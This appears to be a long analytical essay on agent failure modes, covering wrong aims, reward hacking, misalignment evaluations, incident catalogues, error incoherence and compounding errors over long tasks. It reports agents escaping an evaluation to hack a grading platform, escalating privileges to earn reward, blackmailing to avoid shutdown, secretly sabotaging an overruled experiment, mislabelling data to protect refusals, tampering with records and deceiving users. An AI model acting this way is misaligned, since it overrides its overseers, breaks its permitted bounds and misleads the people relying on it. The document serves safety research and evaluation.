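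*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent incident of 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented it. If Khlaaf is right, the incident supports the claim that good design can contain agents, but it also weakens the prediction that developers will adopt good design without outside pressure, since a leading AI company had not done so.

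Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be fiercer than usual, or a single company might become so large that its mistakes harm everyone before the market can punish it. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes widespread data loss. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against cyberattacks.

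*AI as Normal Technology* treats agents that deceive their developers as a solvable engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on several layers of defence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that control can be enough without alignment. Permission limits and tests work well against an agent that makes mistakes, but an agent with the wrong aim may look for ways around them.

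## The case that agents amplify wrong aims more than mistakes

People who worry most about wrong aims think the main danger is that a persistent agent that plans well will find a way past obstacles, including ones that somebody put there on purpose. The aim doesn't have to be sinister, since "finish the task, whatever it takes" is enough to cause this.

On this view, more capability can make matters worse. Suppose an agent tries $k$ different ways around a barrier, and each has an independent probability $q$ of working. The agent gets through with probability

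$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

In a hypothetical example, a weak agent that makes 50 attempts to get past a barrier, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, gets through about 5 per cent of the time. A stronger agent that makes 500 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, gets through more than 99 per cent of the time. The stronger agent probably makes fewer mistakes as well, but a barrier that usually stops the weak agent will rarely stop it.

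### How training can reward going out of bounds

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt that ends with "this can't be done" normally scores nothing, even when that is correct.

Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times. It succeeds honestly 400 times and another 10 times by getting around a restriction without the grader detecting it. Of the 410 attempts that training reinforces, about 2 per cent broke the rules. If the task is broken and has no honest solution, only those 10 attempts score, so training reinforces only rule-breaking. Even if the instructions forbid rule-breaking, they don't affect the scores unless the grader also checks for violations.

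OpenAI found real cases of this when it investigated why its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Its August 2026 technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to edit a post on a practice social media site to show a particular update time. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself administrator access, and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment where the original was stored and copied it, and it earned a reward, as the first agent had.

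Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but it trains on so many tasks that it misses some. The company also finds it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones, because developers often want a clever agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

The hacking happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents rarely gave up on a task. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that could reason for longer also used the board more. OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

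These figures fit the persistence argument well, but they come from a single incident. Hard tasks also take more reasoning, so the two effects are difficult to separate. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the rewards for probing and see whether the behaviour declined.

Another of OpenAI's results suggests that written limits may matter. In preliminary experiments, the company repeated the test with the harness and standing instructions from its Codex product, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. The agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The harness and instructions changed together, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that developers can restrain a persistent model without retraining it.

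### Tests that offer a forbidden route

Some researchers study wrong aims by giving an agent a strong goal and an obvious but unethical way to achieve it. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study led by Aengus Lynch, which placed models from across the AI industry in fictional scenarios. In one, an agent could blackmail an engineer to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finishing its work. Others involved corporate espionage and murder. Models from several companies sometimes chose the harmful option.

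*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Although these tests seem to fit the persistence argument, with a goal, an obstacle and a way around it, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models to how the models were trained. Almost all of their safety training was ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, they argue, the models fell back on what they had absorbed from their original training text, which includes many science-fiction stories about AIs that turn on people. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs made test models behave better.

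Later reinforcement learning did not undo these improvements, and behaviour kept improving during it. If rewards for finishing tasks had caused the blackmail, we would expect more of those rewards to make it worse. The persistence mechanism may therefore explain OpenAI's incident but not the blackmail.

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining the harmful option in similar scenarios. This reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

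According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment tests. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

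### What newer models do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used new scenarios in their follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an agent at a simulated AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead overrules it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

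Of the eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference, and it did so once. The other ten all sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. Four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, interfered openly in 8, 13, 2 and 5 of 20 runs each. These counts show no steady trend, so greater capability alone does not seem to make this behaviour worse.

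The researchers warn against treating these figures as a ranking. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of that model's 20 runs, its output also included a suspicion that it was being tested.

Lynch and colleagues' most convincing evidence that an aim can distort an agent's work comes from a simpler experiment, in which they asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. The error rate fell to 3 per cent when it was told that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead.

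The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so carelessness can't explain the difference. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in about 17 per cent of cases under the first prompt, even with an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

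The wrong aim can also belong to the user, in which case the agent needs only the competence to carry it out. In another simulation, the founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to tidy up company files that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

### Incidents outside simulations

Lynch and colleagues also recount a real case. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

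The evaluation group METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In June 2026 it listed 44 cases. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and 24 came from public documents, mostly the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenarios.

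The catalogue rates each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers actions within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown. An AI grader then places each incident within its tier.

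Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

This incident count can't give a rate, because the number of uneventful tasks is unknown. METR chose its 18 test cases as the most interesting of more than 100 in which models had cheated, and for the rest it relied largely on what companies chose to publish. Anthropic's safety reports account for 21 incidents, which may mean only that Anthropic discloses more. Since the catalogue excludes honest mistakes by design, it can't show whether wrong aims do more harm than mistakes.

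Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread across 10 runs (about 8 per cent). One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. However, the institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access, so the rate in everyday use could be very different.

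The evidence so far for the wrong-aims argument is mostly of agents that go too far to complete a task, rather than agents that seek long-term power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

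### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The main challenge to this view comes from researchers who doubt that most AI failures serve any aim at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and examined whether they failed in the same way. They split the average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part, the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ from one run to the next. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should have high bias, while one that fails in a new way each time should have high variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

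$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

Consider an agent that repairs a program, after which ten automatic tests check the repair. Score each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so that a perfect repair scores 1 on all ten. If the agent passes a particular test in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the average squared error on that test is $1-p$. Of this, $(1-p)^2$ is squared bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. Averaging over the ten tests gives the following results for three invented agents:

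| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails the same two tests in every run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B fails each test in 20 per cent of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C fails each test in 1 per cent of runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. Agent C is by far the most reliable but has the highest incoherence, because incoherence depends on the kind of errors an agent makes, not on how many it makes.

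Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

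Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and software repair into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

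They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. If so, many of the defences that work against ordinary mistakes would also work against most AI failures.

### Replies to the "Hot Mess" results

Much of the persistence argument survives the "Hot Mess" results, given the paper's own reservations. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, on which they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where the objective itself is wrong, consistent errors will dominate as models improve, and they recommend more research on reward hacking. The objective was wrong in OpenAI's broken training tasks, where the grader rewarded agents for something the developers did not want. The "Hot Mess" results therefore weaken the argument mainly for goals that arise without anyone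 rewarding them.

A second weakness is in the test meant to rule out difficulty. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's possible answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would disagree more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. This objection seems weaker for the software repairs, which have no fixed list of answers, although a longer repair may also allow more ways to go wrong.

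RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that readers will wrongly take "incoherence" to mean muddled or ineffective. He imagines a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias, which would be extremely capable but, like agent C in the table, have very high incoherence. A co-author of the paper agreed that the term had caused confusion, and the team revised its blog post to say that incoherence measures only the make-up of the errors.

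RobertM also objects that the tests would miss a scheming model, one that behaves well under observation while pursuing another goal. An author replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome people don't want. But the measurements can detect that bias only if the model acts on its goal while researchers are watching. Until then, its few errors could look like harmless noise.

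### Are inconsistent agents safer?

One of the paper's authors thinks an agent's unwanted goal is less dangerous if it changes from one run to the next, because the agent's copies will not work together towards it and the agent itself won't pursue it for long.

Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. Suppose two copies of a model check the same document and each misses a fault 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time, but if both are biased towards overlooking that fault, the second copy adds nothing. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions, where averaging more answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

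But inconsistent agents can still do great harm. The original blog post about the paper said that "incoherent AI isn't safe AI", since industrial accidents can be serious. Greater capability may also outweigh inconsistency. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a rule of thumb from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and co-wrote the later paper. Under this rule, an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective at pursuing a goal, including a wrong one.

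An agent can also keep the same aim while changing its methods. If it tries a different forbidden route in every run, its behaviour looks erratic, but the variety helps it find a gap that a more predictable agent would miss. OpenAI's agents posted the login details and techniques they found to their message board, so later agents could use a route that only one agent had discovered.

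## Do small errors compound over long tasks?

An agent with the right aim can still fail a long task through ordinary mistakes, because a long task has more places to make one. In the simplest model, the formula behind the capability argument, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. When the error rate $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is small, the 50 per cent horizon (the number of steps the agent has even odds of completing) is roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$. This gives the 69 and 693 steps calculated earlier, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If an operator wants 99 per cent success instead, the horizon shrinks to one step at 99 per cent accuracy and ten steps at 99.9 per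 cent.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argued that if every token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. Sinha and colleagues used the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

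Both readings assume that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them, so a single error spoils the task. The last assumption did not hold in the port of Bun to Rust, which had 19 known faults in 535,496 lines, or about one per 28,000 lines. At that rate, the chance of a port with no faults would have been about one in 180 million, so by the formula, the project was practically certain to fail. But the faults were small enough for the team to fix them one by one.

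### When one mistake leads to the next

Errors stop being independent when a mistake changes the situation in which the agent acts next. The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step as long as it stays in situations the expert also met. After one error, it may reach a situation the expert never met, so the recordings don't show what to do, just as watching perfect driving doesn't show a student how to recover after drifting onto the grass. In the worst case, the learner then gets every later step wrong too.

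To see what this costs, count the wrong steps in a task of $T$ steps. With probability $\varepsilon$ the first error comes at step 1 and all $T$ steps are wrong. With probability at most $\varepsilon$ it comes at step 2 and $T-1$ steps are wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. A task twice as long can go about four times as wrong.

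Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy the following year. In their method, DAgger, the learner performs the task and the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached. The learner also trains on those corrections, which gives it practice at recovering from mistakes. If each mistake leads to at most $u$ wrong steps before the learner recovers, the total number of wrong steps is at most about $u\,\varepsilon\,T$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length.

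The table gives these limits for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Steps in the task | Each error costs one step | Recovery within five steps | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2 | 80 |

The last two columns are worst cases, and a real agent may do much better. An agent that wanders off course will often reach a familiar situation or happen to take the right next action anyway. The theorems are still useful because they identify the cost of a single mistake, $u$, as decisive. Practice lowers $u$ only where recovery is possible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database at step 3, then $u$ is close to the length of the task, and the bound is quadratic again however well the agent was trained.

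Language models are first trained to imitate people by continuing text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then makes them attempt tasks themselves and continue from their own mistakes, although a grader's score provides much less information than an expert's corrections would. The theory gives a reason to expect such training to reduce compounding, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

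### What repair is worth

An agent that repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors in time has an effective error rate of $\varepsilon(1-r)$. Without repairs, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. Repairing nine errors in ten gives it the same chance on a 693-step task.

This calculation assumes that checking does no harm of its own. A careless checker also "repairs" steps that were right. If it spoils a fraction $f$ of them, the effective error rate becomes

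$$\varepsilon(1-r) + (1-\varepsilon)f.$$

If $f$ is just 0.5%, the horizon in the example falls from 693 steps to about 116. Most of the benefit is lost, even though the checker still catches nine in ten errors and leaves alone 199 of every 200 correct steps.

According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside feedback, such as a test result, on whether it was right. They count this among the survey's most consequential findings. An agent gets such feedback when it runs its program and reads the output, but not when it rereads its own summary of a contract.

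### An experiment with a running sum

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task so easy that hardly any step should go wrong. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. In one example, "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next two words stand for −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

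The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because each turn lists the words to look up and the dictionary is in the model's context. It therefore tests only execution, meaning carrying out a known plan. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total still gets credit for that turn, so one error does not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one word per turn and without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, and larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent to produce that result, which is too high for a model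 that starts out nearly perfect, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

The models were close to perfect over long runs when the researchers tested value lookup and addition separately, with no total to maintain. They got worse when they had to look up new values and keep track of a total at the same time.

Two explanations remained for the decline. The context gets longer with each turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. Or the model's earlier mistakes, which stay in that context, might make new ones more likely. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any decline that remains with an error-free history must come from length, and any further decline as errors are added must come from the errors.

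Both effects appeared. With a clean history, small models were still worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the large ones, and it fell further with more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue text continues the patterns it finds, including a pattern of wrong sums. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, which would explain why size did not prevent the drop.

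Self-conditioning amplifies errors in the strict sense, because one mistake makes later ones more likely. In an invented example, an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 per cent afterwards. If it errs on the first of 100 steps, it will make an average of 5.95 errors, including the first. Without self-conditioning it would average 1.99, so the amplification factor is about 3.

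### What cured self-conditioning, and what didn't

When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason at length before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that these models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text. The other is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

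Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking models without this training to think step by step left the effect in place.
- Telling models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved early on, then ran out of context sooner because of all the extra text. The thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck.
- Taking a majority vote among many parallel answers helped only slightly.
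- Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but this works here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent repairing a program may need to know what it tried two hours ago.

Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers gave models increasingly long lists of words to add up at once and found the longest list each could get right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models they tested got beyond six words, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The table below shows the results for thinking models. The right-hand column is calculated from the simple formula, so it holds only if the error rate was constant and errors were independent.

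| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80 per cent success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps.

The experiment isolates one mechanism well, but this makes it less realistic. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, there may be several correct plans, and steps differ in difficulty. Their count of flawless steps also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and later fixes it. They describe the results as observations about current models, which further training might change, and the models are now more than a year old. Most agents in use today think before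 acting, so the strongest form of self-conditioning may no longer affect them, at least for tasks as simple as this one.

More realistic tasks show signs of something similar. The same researchers examined failed attempts that others had annotated on three benchmarks: GAIA, which sets research questions for general assistants; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They estimated that agents kept repeating an earlier mistake or built on it in about 20 per cent of the failures in GAIA, 33 per cent in WebShop and 48 per cent in ALFWorld. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of finishing.

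These figures are shares of failures, not of all attempts, and someone had to read and judge each failure. Nobody edited the histories either, so the logs alone don't show whether an agent that makes the same mistake five times is copying its first attempt or lacks the knowledge to do better.

### How long a task agents can now complete

Most evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, which pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to those times. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time people take, and that agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems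 don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, with a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model at the time. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, raised the record to about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results as a horizon of about one working week, doubling about every 3.6 months.

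| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | About 50 minutes |
| o3 (spring 2025) | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (summer 2025) | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (late 2026) | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 48-fold in under two years. In the simple model, uncorrected errors per hour of human work would have to fall 48-fold to produce that growth. Agents could have achieved this by making fewer errors, repairing more of them, or both, and the horizon doesn't show which. METR's original paper attributed progress mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

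Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the tests then contained few tasks hard enough for the model. METR considers any reading above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long humans take are estimates rather than measurements. Choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

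ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the horizons to test how much they depend on the human times. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Changing the trend would take a different kind of error, for example if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for that.

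### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord connected METR's results to the simple formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He replaced steps with minutes of human work and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, however long the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. An agent's success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

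$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this fitted METR's early data fairly well, and suggested that long tasks might consist of many sub-tasks, any of which can sink the whole. He also noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

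The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon about one sixty-ninth. Measured horizons don't fit this prediction well. In METR's first paper, 80 per cent horizons were already only about a fifth of 50 per cent horizons. For Opus 4.6, the February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 14. (The 14.5-hour figure predates the correction in March.) The model would have put the 80 per cent horizon at more than four and a half hours, so anyone who used it to decide how much work to give that agent would have given it far too much.

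Repeated attempts at the same task are even harder to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the half-life model implies that each run has a roughly even chance of success, so at most about 7 per cent of these tasks should end the same way in all six runs. But GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of them and failed in every run on another third. The outcome usually depended more on the task than on chance errors during the run.

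Mixing easy and hard tasks also explains the gap between the two horizons. Suppose an agent errs on 10 per cent of steps in one kind of work and 0.1 per cent in another, and half its tasks are of each kind. Its overall success rate stays above 80 per cent only for tasks of up to four steps, because it fails so often at the first kind. But the rate stays above 50 per cent for tasks of up to 32 steps, eight times as long, and is still 41 per cent at 200 steps, where almost all the successes come from the second kind.

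In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task is for an AI, and compared this with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, difficulty would rise noticeably over this range, and an agent that completes 98 per cent of two-minute tasks would complete only about 74 per cent of 30-minute tasks. Beyond half an hour, difficulty climbs steadily again, so extending the tasks an agent can complete from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a bigger achievement than extending them from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

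The half-life therefore summarises average performance but is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on any particular task. If failures cluster in certain kinds of work, an operator can identify those kinds and keep the agent away from them, and lengthening a task lowers the success rate less than the formula predicts. But such clustering doesn't show that errors have stopped compounding within a task. An agent that gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong will fail a 50-step task more than 99 times in 100, so its results will look consistent.

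### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

An agent's ability to recover from an error depends heavily on whether the error is explicit or silent, because the agent can only repair what it, or something around it, has noticed. Explicit errors produce a signal, such as a failed command or a compiler message, while silent errors do not, as when a program runs but gives the wrong total.

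The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues provides the most direct evidence from 2026. Most of the agents it tested coped with broken tools, which an agent can usually detect, but newer models were mostly worse than older ones at recognising their own failures on research tasks. These results come from separate tests, so the comparison is indirect. A cleaner experiment would introduce the same fault twice, once with an error message and once without.

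Bun's agents had the same uneven record. They worked through the error messages from code that didn't compile, but the fault that appeared only in the finished build produced no message and got past both the reviewers and the tests.

Many tests of recovery include only errors that the agent is alerted to. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of characters in an online survival game whose world keeps its state between sessions. It measures recovery by checking whether an agent chooses a new plot after the game rejects a building site, fetches more materials after the game reports a shortage, or wins a later fight after a defeat. The agents differed in how well they recovered. But the game signalled the problem in each case, so a high score would not show that an agent could spot an unreported error, such as an outdated note about where it left its tools.

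A little arithmetic shows why silent errors come to dominate as agents improve. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps and a fifth of those errors are silent. It repairs 95 per cent of the explicit ones and 10 per cent of the silent ones. The rate of errors that survive is

$$0.01 \times (0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.0022,$$

for a 50 per cent horizon of about 315 steps. Silent errors were only a fifth of the total to begin with, but they make up more than four fifths of what is left. If the agent learned to repair every explicit error, its horizon would rise only to about 385 steps. Repairing 55 per cent of the silent ones instead would take it to about 530.

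Errors that go uncaught are the most likely to do harm later, because the agent keeps treating them as facts and may even save them to its memory. The length of a task is therefore a less useful warning sign than the quality of the feedback the agent gets along the way. An agent that programs for a week against a good test suite will regularly see tests fail when it makes mistakes, while one that does market research for an afternoon may get no such signal, even if much of its work is wrong.

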